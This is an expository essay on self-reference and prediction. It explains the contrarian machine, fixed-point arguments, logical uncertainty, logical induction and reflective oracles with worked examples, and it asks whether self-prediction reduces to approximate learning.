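# Do logical induction and reflective oracles show that self-reference reduces to approximate learning?

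## Why exact self-prediction fails, and what it would mean for learning to replace it

In the theory of reasoning, self-reference occurs when a reasoner forms beliefs about itself. It causes trouble when a forecast helps to bring about or prevent the event it predicts, as when a published poll changes the vote, or a computer program predicts its own next output and then acts on the prediction. An astronomer who forecasts an eclipse avoids this problem because the forecast has no effect on the moon. Logicians and computer scientists have drawn paradoxes and impossibility proofs from self-referential cases since the 1930s. Theorists of rational agency meet them too, because a reasoner that belongs to the world it studies has to predict itself as well.

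Two mathematical constructions let such a reasoner hold beliefs about itself without contradiction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is a black box that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same black box. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises those probabilities day by day. Both constructions use probabilities where older approaches required a yes or a no. Their success raises the possibility that self-prediction was never a separate problem, and that a reasoner that learns well enough about computations in general will also learn about itself.

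### The contrarian machine

Suppose that someone offers a perfect predictor, P. It accepts the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1, and it replies with the output that the program will give. It always replies and it is never wrong. Other programs may call it as a subroutine. Now write a program C that does the following:

1. Obtain a copy of C's own text.
2. Submit that text to P and wait for the reply.
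3. If the reply is 1, output 0. If the reply is 0, output 1.

The first step is ordinary programming. A program can contain a template of itself and instructions for filling it in. Programmers call such a program a quine.

When C runs, it outputs 0 if P predicts 1 and 1 if P predicts 0, so P is wrong either way. P can only predict 0 or 1, so no such P exists.

The argument assumes nothing about how P works, so more data and faster hardware would not help. It applies even if P is a black box rather than a program, provided that C can consult it. Turing called such boxes oracles and studied machines with access to them. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*, the theory ordinarily yields a hierarchy in which machines of type B can settle which machines of type A halt, machines of type C can do this for types A and B, and no type can settle which of its own machines halt.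 A reflective oracle is meant to remove this hierarchy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a machine that may query the oracle about machines that also query the oracle, which reintroduces the liar paradox.

Since the three steps of C are all legitimate, some part of the description of P must be given up. One option is to drop the requirement that P always reply. If P works by simulation, for example, it predicts C by running C, which calls P on C, which runs C again, and the calls never return. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same regress for two agents that each try to run the other.

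Keeping C from using P is difficult. If P is an ordinary program, anyone who has its code can copy it into C, and a reasoner that predicts itself can hardly hide its predictions from itself. The remaining option, which both constructions use, is to let P give an answer less definite than a fixed 0 or 1. For the contrarian machine, a reflective oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The contrarian machine resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is false if true and true if false. Gödel's diagonal lemma shows how to build such sentences inside arithmetic, which has no phrase like "this sentence". For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence S such that arithmetic proves S equivalent to the statement that S has the property. The construction is again a quine, with numbers coding the text. If the property is "has no proof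 from the axioms", S amounts to "There is no proof of this sentence." The axioms, if consistent, cannot prove S. This is not a contradiction, because being provable and being true can differ. Turing's halting argument has exactly the same structure as the contrarian machine. Given a supposed test for whether programs halt, he builds a program that halts if and only if the test classifies it as running forever.

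The diagonal lemma also applies to properties that mention probabilities, such as "the reasoner gives this sentence less than 50%", so replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities does not by itself make self-prediction possible. Whether self-prediction succeeds also depends on how the outcome changes with the probability the reasoner assigns.

### Predictions that stay right after the reaction

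Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty of exact self-prediction with a cartographer who has to map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so whatever the cartographer draws will be wrong. An accurate map would have to remain accurate after the builders had seen it.

In one variable, this is simple algebra. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability once the world has reacted to the announcement. The announcement is right if f(p) = p. Such a value of p is called a fixed point of f.

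A contrarian that reads p might react abruptly, with f(p) = 1 when p is below 1/2 and f(p) = 0 when p is 1/2 or more. Since f only yields 0 or 1, only 0 and 1 could be fixed points. But f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so f has no fixed point and every announcement is wrong. On a graph, the line y = p, where announcements would be correct, passes through the gap where f jumps.

Now suppose the reaction changes gradually instead of jumping, so that f is 1 up to p = 0.4, falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 0.6, and stays at 0 after that. Between 0.4 and 0.6, f(p) = 3 − 5p, which equals p when p = 1/2, so if the forecast is 50%, the event happens 50% of the time. Narrowing the interval to between 0.499 and 0.501 leaves the fixed point at 1/2. If f instead falls between 0.65 and 0.75, the fixed point is about 0.68, and it moves towards 0.7 as the interval shrinks around 0.7. A steeper reaction puts the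 correct forecast closer to the point where the reaction turns.

If f is continuous, it must have a fixed point. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Because it varies without jumps, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite list of probabilities. If the world's reaction to each probability depends continuously on the whole list, at least one list exactly matches the reaction to it. A reasoner needs this stronger version because it holds many beliefs about itself, and any of them may affect the others.

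The theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but it does not provide a fast way to find one, and there may be several. For example, if a person does whatever the forecaster announces, then f(p) = p for every p, and every forecast is correct.

Both constructions can use the theorem without banning programs that behave abruptly. Reflective oracles limit what a program can find out, because the oracle may randomise its answer when a probability falls exactly at the threshold the program asks about. Logical induction smooths the test that predictions have to pass, in which imaginary bettors try to make money from the reasoner's errors. As Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment under Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a bettor is not allowed, for example, to back a claim whenever its probability is above 60% and bet against it otherwise. The bets have to change gradually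 across some small interval around 60%, and Brouwer's theorem then gives probabilities at which the bettor wants to make no bet.

Game theorists have used the same solution for decades. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who want to win and can each predict the other better than chance face a problem like the liar paradox, since each would act to falsify the other's prediction. If both play each move with probability 1/3, neither has a reason to change, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory assumes the players already know what the world looks like, without explaining how they could come to know it by learning about each other. The same objection applies to fixed points generally.

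### Uncertainty about a known computation

The contrarian machine involves no randomness, so a probability for its output represents uncertainty about what a known computation will output. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the idea with a computer whose algorithm is known. An onlooker may be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss that nobody saw. That uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. The onlooker may also be unsure because the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the onlooker has not done the calculation. Thinking removes that uncertainty without any new observation. Yuan gives two more cases. Most people would assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, although the digit is already settled.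 A mathematician who has tried no divisors would put the chance that a large number N is prime at about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

Standard probability theory does not allow these reasonable opinions. Its laws require whatever follows from a statement to be at least as probable as the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, that fact follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian reasoner, one that always obeys the laws of probability, must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

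Demski and Garrabrant point out that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. They also reject the obvious repair of starting with inconsistent probabilities and updating them on each theorem as it is proved, because the resulting beliefs swing wildly and do not approach sensible estimates.

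A reasoner that has its own source code is in this position with respect to its own future opinions. It has the complete program that will compute tomorrow's opinions but has not yet run it. In this respect, predicting oneself resembles predicting the digits of π, only with a longer program. But the contrarian machine's output depends on what is guessed, unlike the digits of π.

### What the reduction would have to establish

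The thought that self-reference reduces to approximate learning contains three separate claims, and a writer could accept one and reject the next.

The *consistency claim* is that probabilistic beliefs about oneself can exist without contradiction. A theorem can settle it by showing that all programs in some stated class, including contrarian machines, can be assigned probabilities that stay right, or nearly right, after the programs respond to them. A contrarian that reads the exact probability and switches its behavior at 1/2 makes every exact probability wrong, so the theorem must either limit what programs can read or relax the standard of being right. The theorem's value depends on how mild the limit or relaxation is.

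The *learning claim* is stronger: a general predictor with no special machinery for self-reference comes to hold such beliefs through ordinary error correction. A proof that a fixed point exists cannot establish this, because a predictor can keep correcting its errors without ever settling at the fixed point. Take the sliding reaction from earlier, with its fixed point at 1/2, and a predictor that starts at 0.45 and always announces the frequency it has just observed. It moves from 0.45 to 0.75, then to 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A more cautious predictor that moves a tenth of the way towards each observed frequency goes from 0.45 to 0.48 to 0.492 and settles at 1/2. The learning claim therefore needs a predictor whose rule does not treat predictions about itself as a special case, together with a proof or experiment showing that, within the computing time it actually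 has, its errors about itself shrink much as its errors about other computations do. A predictor that solved for a fixed point at every step would be a borderline case, since that step might count as special machinery.

The *sufficiency claim* adds that once consistency and learning hold, self-reference poses no further problem for reasoning or action. One clear counterexample would refute this, namely a reasoner that has accurate beliefs about itself but still goes wrong because those beliefs are about itself. There are several candidates. When every forecast would come true if announced, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. An agent certain that it will not take an action gets zero divided by zero when it computes the probability of an outcome given that action. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, limits how far a reasoner that relies on proof can trust its own proofs.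 To defend sufficiency, one would have to show that these difficulties disappear for a good enough learner or have a source other than self-reference.

### Who has held views of this kind

No researcher working on these constructions appears to defend the full claim, which includes sufficiency. The online essay *World-models containing self-models* comes closest to stating the learning claim plainly. Its author, addressed as Daniel in the replies, grants that self-modelling is a problem for uncomputable ideals such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment but is not itself computable. He thinks reflective oracles largely solve the problem for such ideals. For computable agents, it does not seem to him "a very hard problem", because they can learn about themselves along with the rest of the world.

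Daniel's example is a system that learns by trial and error which state follows from each state and action, then plans by searching through sequences of actions. One action gives a fair reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The system's model learns the effects of that action and of doing nothing, but not that the first forces the second, so the planner keeps searching as if the system could choose freely at every step. Daniel proposes also learning a model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, which would capture the system's own behaviour as one more regularity. He is far from sure that this solves the problem.

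The main critic, whom Daniel addresses as Jessica, replied that the remedy makes predictions without modeling the agent itself. If some feature of the agent's code affects the outcome, a model that maps states to states cannot work that out from the code in advance. She also gave an argument from size, which is harder to answer. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis up to l bits long and runs each for time t. There are about 2^l hypotheses, so the whole agent needs about 2^l × t steps. A hypothesis that describes the agent has only t steps to predict a computation 2^l times as long, or about a million times as long for l = 20. This argument doesn't depend on paradox, because the same limit would apply to predicting a program of that length that did nothing to contradict the prediction.

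At the end of the exchange, Daniel suggested that self-modelling is basically an application of working out how to think about hypotheses that are very large or resemble oneself, and the critic said she knew of nothing specific that did not fit. Both then treated self-reference as a case of logical uncertainty, which counts in favour of the reduction. But they had no theory of logical uncertainty to reduce it to, and the critic's argument about size implies that such a theory would have to do a lot. Another participant expected workable algorithms to resemble Daniel's, with an agent that does not treat itself specially, "except for correlation between its decision and the agent's output". That exception concerns action, and the sufficiency claim does not allow for it.

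A dispute from the same years concerned whether MIRI's research would help engineers build aligned AI. MIRI used the name "highly reliable agent design" for its search for principled theories of reasoning and decision, including logical uncertainty. Its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a write-up of the programme's motivations by Jessica Taylor, a co-author of both constructions. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, gave the programme only about a 10% chance of greatly helping researchers to build aligned AI systems, even if it reached maturity. He thought that systems could learn to reason from human examples, and that a formal theory of logical uncertainty probably wouldn't be a prerequisite. MIRI's side replied that any system that reasons realistically about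 the physical world has to handle logical as well as empirical uncertainty. Because the dispute was about what engineers need rather than about self-reference, one can believe that trained systems will cope with self-prediction in practice and still think that nobody has explained how they could.

Demski and Garrabrant most clearly resist reducing self-reference to approximate learning. They study embedded agents, which are parts of their environment, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. They list self-reference as a major obstacle to a theory of such agents, and they hold that it makes a fully accurate model of the world in a certain sense impossible, not merely impractical. They say embedded agents must solve several problems "different in kind" from approximate Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they also credit reflective oracles with a very general solution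 to one of these problems, getting agents to give some probability to each other's true behaviour, and they call logical induction an early attempt at another. Because their remark about difference in kind covers all of embedded agency, including choice and delegation, it counts against sufficiency more than against consistency or learning.

The inventors of logical induction claimed less than the reduction would need. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of their work, says that allowing beliefs to be probabilistic circumvents the potential paradoxes of self-reference. That is close to the consistency claim word for word. The 2016 paper adds a form of the learning claim, that their reasoner learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. But it presents the method as a partial solution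 to logical uncertainty and says explicitly that the algorithm does not make decisions.

Garrabrant and colleagues also raised the best short objection to the reduction. They proved that their reasoner does well on a version of Turing's halting problem. If it is given a list of programs that all halt, and the nth program takes only a modest time to write down, then by day n it is nearly certain that the nth program halts, however long the program takes to run. If the programs provably never halt, it learns to expect that instead. But they acknowledged that one could fairly object that the crux of such problems is diagonalisation, the construction of a case that depends on the verdict about it, and that good prediction is beside the point.

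The objection is correct about the halting theorems. Each theorem covers a list of machines that either all halt or all run forever. A list of contrarian machines need not be uniform in this way, because what each machine does depends on the forecast, so success with cooperative programs doesn't establish a result about contrarian ones. "Logical Induction" therefore proves separate results about sentences that mention the reasoner's own probabilities.

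## Reflective oracles: consistent answers about machines that consult the oracle

The perfect predictor P failed because it had to name a definite output for every program, including programs that consulted it. A reflective oracle answers a narrower question: whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold. It may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves that such an oracle can answer correctly about every program that consults it, including contrarian machines.

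### Oracle machines and thresholds

An oracle machine is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One tosses a coin with any chosen rational probability of heads. The other queries the oracle, O, which answers yes or no. A query consists of the text of an oracle machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may query O while it runs, including about M itself.

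The oracle's answers can be random too. Each query has a fixed probability of receiving a yes, and each answer is independent of all earlier ones, even when a machine repeats a query. A list of these probabilities, one for each pair of machine and threshold, therefore describes an oracle completely. The definition so far does not require the oracle's answers to be true.

The word "reflective" adds that requirement. In the form that Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses, O is reflective if every machine M has a number q such that

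P(M outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0),

where M runs with O itself as its oracle, and O answers every query about M by comparing the threshold p with q:

- if p < q, O answers yes with certainty;
- if p > q, O answers no with certainty;
- if p = q, O may answer yes with any probability at all.

The oracle's freedom at equality avoids diagonalisation, according to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, which announced the construction. If M is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1, the two bounds on q coincide, and q equals the probability that M outputs 1. The bounds can differ only if M might run forever.

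A machine can estimate q to any precision by repeated halving. It asks the oracle about 1/2, then about 3/4 after a yes or 1/4 after a no, and so on. Twenty queries narrow q down to an interval about a millionth wide. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the search works even if one of the thresholds equals q. The answer to that query is random, but q is an endpoint of both halves, so the search closes in on it either way. But no finite number of queries can establish that q is exactly 1/2.

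### Two contrarian machines, worked through

Let C be the contrarian machine that queries O about itself with threshold 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that O answers yes. Then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. Since C always halts, q = 1 − r.

If r is greater than 1/2, then q is less than 1/2. The threshold exceeds q, so by definition the oracle must answer no with certainty. That makes r equal to 0, a contradiction. If r is less than 1/2, then q is greater than 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes with certainty. That makes r equal to 1, again a contradiction. If r = 1/2, then q = 1/2, which equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability, including 1/2. Every reflective oracle must therefore toss a fair coin for C, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* also notes.

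For other contrarians, the coin may be biased. Let D do the same as C, but with threshold 0.3. Again q = 1 − r. If r is above 0.7, q is below 0.3, so O must always answer no and r must be 0. If r is below 0.7, q is above 0.3, so O must always answer yes and r must be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 0.7. The oracle answers yes 70% of the time, and D outputs 1 the other 30%, which is exactly the threshold. For any threshold t strictly between 0 and 1, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers yes with probability 1 − t and the machine outputs 1 with probability t. This agrees with the earlier sliding reactions, where a steeper reaction moved the correct forecast closer to the point where the reaction turned.

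As D shows, the probability r of a yes and the machine's own probability q of outputting 1 are different quantities. The value of r depends on how the machine uses the answers. Take a machine that queries O about itself twice, each time with threshold 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. Because the answers are independent, q = (1 − r)². By the same elimination as before, q must still be 1/2, which makes r about 0.29.

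Suppose a contrarian measures its own q more finely before acting, by running the halving search for twenty steps and then outputting 0 if its estimate is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below. The first query, at threshold 1/2, already determines which side of 1/2 the estimate will fall on, so the other nineteen don't affect the output and the machine behaves just like C.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

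Each of these examples concerns one machine, but the definition has to hold for all oracle machines at once, including machines that query O about each other in long loops. It is also circular, because the answers depend on the machines' probabilities, which depend on the answers. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano restate this circular definition as a fixed-point problem.

The proof starts from a candidate, which consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The list called "query" gives, for each machine and threshold, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The list called "eval" gives, for each machine, a proposed value of q. Oracle machines and rational thresholds can both be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a candidate amounts to one infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. The fixed-point theorem applies to this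 cube.

Next comes a rule that assigns to each candidate a set of acceptable revisions. The revised query entry for M and p must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p, and it may be anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The revised eval entry comes from following M for a single step. The state of a machine after one step counts as a machine in its own right, so the old eval list already contains a number for it. There are four cases:

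1. If M takes an ordinary computing step, its new value is the old value of the state that follows.
2. If M tosses a coin, its new value is the average of the old values of the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
3. If M calls the oracle, its new value is again a weighted average, with the weights taken from the old query list.
4. If M halts, its new value is 1 or 0, according to its output. (After any other output the value is arbitrary.)

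A fixed point is a candidate that appears among its own acceptable revisions. Given a fixed point, we define the oracle to answer with the probabilities in the query list. Induction on the number of steps T then shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. As T grows, these bounds become the inequality in the definition, with eval(M) as q.

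It remains to show that a fixed point exists. Because a tie leaves a whole range of revisions acceptable, the proof needs a theorem about rules that send each point to a set. Brouwer's theorem covers only rules that send each point to a single point, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem, in a version that Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. This theorem requires the space of candidates to be compact, which roughly means that every infinite sequence of candidates keeps returning arbitrarily close to some candidate in the space. The space and every set of acceptable revisions must also be convex, meaning that they contain the straight line segment between any two of their points.

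Randomised answers provide the convexity. If the oracle could only answer yes or no, every query entry would be 0 or 1. The candidates would then be isolated corners in those dimensions, and the midpoint between two corners is not a corner. When the entries can be any probability, the candidates fill the whole cube. Randomisation also makes the set of acceptable revisions at a tie the whole interval from 0 to 1, instead of just its two endpoints.

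A graph of r, the required probability of a yes, against q shows this for the contrarian D. The required r is 0 for q below 0.3 and 1 for q above 0.3. At q = 0.3 every value is acceptable, so a vertical segment joins the two levels. D's behaviour gives the line r = 1 − q, which crosses that segment at r = 0.7. The abrupt contrarian considered earlier had no fixed point because its graph had a gap where this one has the vertical segment, and the corresponding line passed through the gap.

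Kakutani's theorem also requires that if a sequence of candidates converges, and acceptable revisions of them converge too, the limit of the revisions is an acceptable revision of the limit of the candidates. If eval(M) is above p in the limit, it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the revised answers from that point are all yes with probability 1, and so is their limit. The same argument works for no when eval(M) is below p. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, which is where the revised answer jumps from no to yes, any answer is acceptable, so the condition holds there too.

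The argument gives no method for finding the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls the argument non-constructive, notes that it uses the axiom of choice, and replaces it with a step-by-step construction. No program can complete that construction and compute the oracle outright.

### Matching pennies between two oracle machines

The same mathematics underlies Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that the connection is exact. In their example, matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable if each player can predict the other. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt would not help a player predict the opponent, because the opponent would be using that oracle too.

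Now both players have a reflective oracle. Each player also has a model of the world, a machine that takes the player's own action as input and returns the outcome. This model includes the opponent's program. Heads is labeled 1 and tails 0, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The player builds a comparison machine E that runs the model once with heads and once with tails, obtains the utilities u(1) and u(0), and outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. Overall, E's probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 exactly when heads has the higher expected utility. The player then queries the oracle about E with threshold 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The player makes only this one call, so it always halts.

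Let a be the probability that the first player chooses heads and b the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability b by choosing heads and 1 − b by choosing tails, so its comparison machine outputs 1 with probability b. The second player's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer no to the second player, who would always play tails. Then b would be 0, the oracle would always answer no to the first player too, and a would be 0, contradicting the assumption. If a were below 1/2, the second player would always play heads, the first would match it, and a would be 1, again a contradiction. So a must be 1/2. Then b must also be 1/2, since any other value would make a either 0 or 1. These are the probabilities of the game's only Nash equilibrium. The mixture comes from the oracle's answers at the threshold,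 as neither player's program contains an instruction to mix its choices.

The general theorem covers any number of players with two actions each, and the construction extends to more actions. Players built this way are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In a two-player game where both win by making the same choice, for example, one reflective oracle leads both to choose heads, another leads both to choose tails, and a third leads each to choose at random.

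The link also gives a more elementary existence proof for finite collections of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game in which each query has a player who chooses yes or no. For the query about the contrarian D, the payoff for yes is the probability that D outputs 1, which is 1 − r, and the payoff for no is always 0.3. A second player copies the first player's mixture so that the payoffs can depend on D's behaviour, and a third keeps the copy accurate by playing a variant of matching pennies against the second. The first player will mix only if both choices have the same payoff, so 1 − r = 0.3 and r = 0.7, as before. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then find suitable answers, provided that the machines make only queries in the collection and call the oracle a bounded number of times.

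Fallenstein and colleagues present reflective oracles as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about equilibrium still applies, but now to the oracle. Although the players no longer need to know each other's strategies in advance, they do need to share an oracle that already contains the answer. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know in common.

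### Machines that never halt

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The definition lets q be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle must still use one cutoff in that range to answer questions about every threshold, as if the missing 30% were divided between the two outputs. For a machine that is certain to run forever, q may be anything from 0 to 1. Such a machine never produces an output, so the step-by-step rule in the existence proof only requires each state to have the same value as the next, and any constant satisfies that.

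The early papers handle this case slightly differently. Fallenstein and colleagues define reflectiveness for machines that halt with probability 1 and extend the definition to other machines in an appendix. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* lets the oracle randomise anywhere between the two bounds, while Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff and call the result a "step reflective oracle". The two definitions agree for machines that halt with probability 1.

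The free choice of q turns every machine, even one that often fails to answer, into a proper source of predictions, with probability q for a 1 and 1 − q for a 0. Kusum calls this the completion of the machine, and it becomes important when a predictor has to weigh all machines as hypotheses. The free choice can also hide whether a program halts. Suppose we test this by querying the oracle about a machine that runs the program and then outputs 1. At threshold 1/2, the oracle answers yes if the program halts, but it may also answer yes if the program never halts, because q is then arbitrary.

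In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) regard the arbitrary division as a conceptual drawback, because machines that never produce an output still contribute made-up probabilities to any average over all machines. They propose another kind of oracle that leaves these probabilities out. They also concede that the drawback matters little for prediction when the true environment always produces an output, since accuracy guarantees still hold. It matters even less for the consistency claim, because a machine that never produces an output has no frequency of 1s that an answer could get wrong.

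### Consistency without learning

The theorem proves the consistency claim for a broad class of machines, which contains every program that can toss coins and ask the oracle any number of threshold questions about any program. For machines certain to halt, q must be exact. The restriction is that machines can only compare q with a threshold and cannot detect when the two are equal.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) helps to show how much is lost through that restriction. Imagine a single program F(n, x) that reproduces every computable function with outputs 0 and 1 as n runs through the whole numbers. No such F can always halt, because 1 − F(x, x) would then be a computable function that differs from the nth function at x = n. Turing's universal machine avoids this contradiction because some programs never halt, which leaves F undefined where the contradiction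 would arise. With a reflective oracle, the post constructs an F that always halts and whose probability of outputting 1 reproduces every function with values from 0 to 1 that an oracle machine can compute in this way. If we write F(n, x) for that probability, the function 1 − F(x, x) is now the nth function for some n, so F(n, n) = 1 − F(n, n), which is satisfied when F(n, n) is 1/2.

The same argument works if any continuous function g replaces "one minus" and the oracle also encodes g. It shows that g has a fixed point, which is Brouwer's theorem again. As noted in the post, this derivation is circular, because a relative of that theorem is used to prove that reflective oracles exist. A function that jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 has no fixed point, so no machine can compute it from threshold answers. The machines therefore can't react abruptly to an exact probability. This seems a mild loss,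 since no physical process that estimates a probability could establish that it was exactly 1/2 either.

A similar result in pure mathematics does not involve agents. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) uses a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, discovered by Joseph Miller, that contains every number in that range that a machine can compute from the sequence. Miller counts a number as computed from the sequence only if every way of writing the sequence down leads to the same number. Cantor's diagonal method produces a number missing from any given sequence, but it does not meet this condition. A machine that follows the method has only approximations to each term, and when a term falls where two of the method's options overlap, the machine's choice can depend on which approximations it received. As with reflective oracles, diagonalisation fails when the machine's result is not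 allowed to depend on a sharp comparison that approximations cannot settle.

The theorem gives much less support to the learning claim. A reflective oracle is never uncertain about ordinary computations. If asked about a program that checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, it immediately gives the correct answer, however long the calculation would take. Its probabilities for contrarian machines are also true frequencies, not estimates of an unfinished calculation. C contains no coin toss of its own, but the oracle's random answer makes its output random, with a true frequency of 1/2. The oracle thus avoids logical uncertainty, the problem a learner would have to start with.

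Nothing in the construction corrects errors either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a suitable set of answers exists, and their machines have access to it from the first step. Repeating their revision rule need not lead to the fixed point, though the rule may look like a learning procedure. For C, if the query and eval entries both start at 0.6 and we skip the steps in which C copies its own text, the pair becomes (1, 0.4) and then (0, 0). It then cycles through (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) forever, without coming near (0.5, 0.5).

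Reflective oracles are also not unique. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself with threshold 1/2 and outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. Then q = r, and the values 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. Wyeth and colleagues explain that if the machines in a set query only about members of that set, any reflective answers about them extend to a complete reflective oracle. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine what the oracle should predict, and the same difficulty arises when agents have to choose among self-fulfilling beliefs. Because reflective oracles can differ, it is also a substantial assumption that reasoners share one. A reflective oracle is guaranteed to be right only about machines that consult that same oracle, so two reasoners with different oracles may mispredict each other.

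One can reply that an idealisation may legitimately study consistency separately from learning. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have limited computing power but defend the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a tractable first approximation that underlies much work in statistics and economics. They suggest that studying ideal agents inside their environment may help distinguish the effects of limited computation from those of being part of the world. Later work follows this plan by giving learning agents access to the oracle.

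The reply is a good defence of the theorem. If no consistent probabilities had existed, no learner could have arrived at them, and the learning claim would have failed. But the learning claim is about predictors with limited time and computation, and the idealisation removes those limits, so success under it is not evidence that a bounded predictor would succeed. The theorem does show that if a bounded predictor goes wrong about a machine that reacts only to threshold answers, the reason cannot be that no correct probability existed.

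## Agents that learn to predict themselves with an oracle's help

Reflective oracles do not learn, but later researchers gave the standard idealised learner, a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are programs, access to one. The resulting agents can start out not knowing how they will behave and learn this from experience, so they are directly relevant to the claim that self-reference reduces to approximate learning.

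### Learning by reweighting hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible next observation after every possible history. It assigns each hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts by taking the weighted average of their probabilities. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave the observation a high probability.

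Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with prior weight w. Because the average includes it, the predictor gives every sequence of observations at least w times its true probability. If we score a forecaster at each step by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, the predictor's total score can exceed that of the truth by at most log₂(1/w). For w = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits over an infinite future, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the predictor's probabilities for the entire future converge to the true ones with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues emphasise that this does not require the world to be stable or repeat itself. The world may even contain other learning agents.

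Solomonoff induction applies this method to all programs and favours simple ones, giving a hypothesis a weight of 2^−K if its shortest description takes K bits. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this to an agent that chooses actions. Its hypotheses are possible environments, represented as programs that receive the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, giving later rewards less weight.

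These guarantees hold only if w is greater than zero. An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive weight to the world it is in, including any other agents it meets. If it also predicts its own actions, that world includes the agent itself.

### Why an ordinary predictor is missing from its own list

The contrarian machine shows why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose the hypotheses are all the bit sequences that a program can generate, and the predictor is also a program. Another program can run the predictor at every step and output whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so it is one of the hypotheses, yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 50%. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. A predictor that does learn them all must be more powerful than any program, which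 places it outside its own set of hypotheses.

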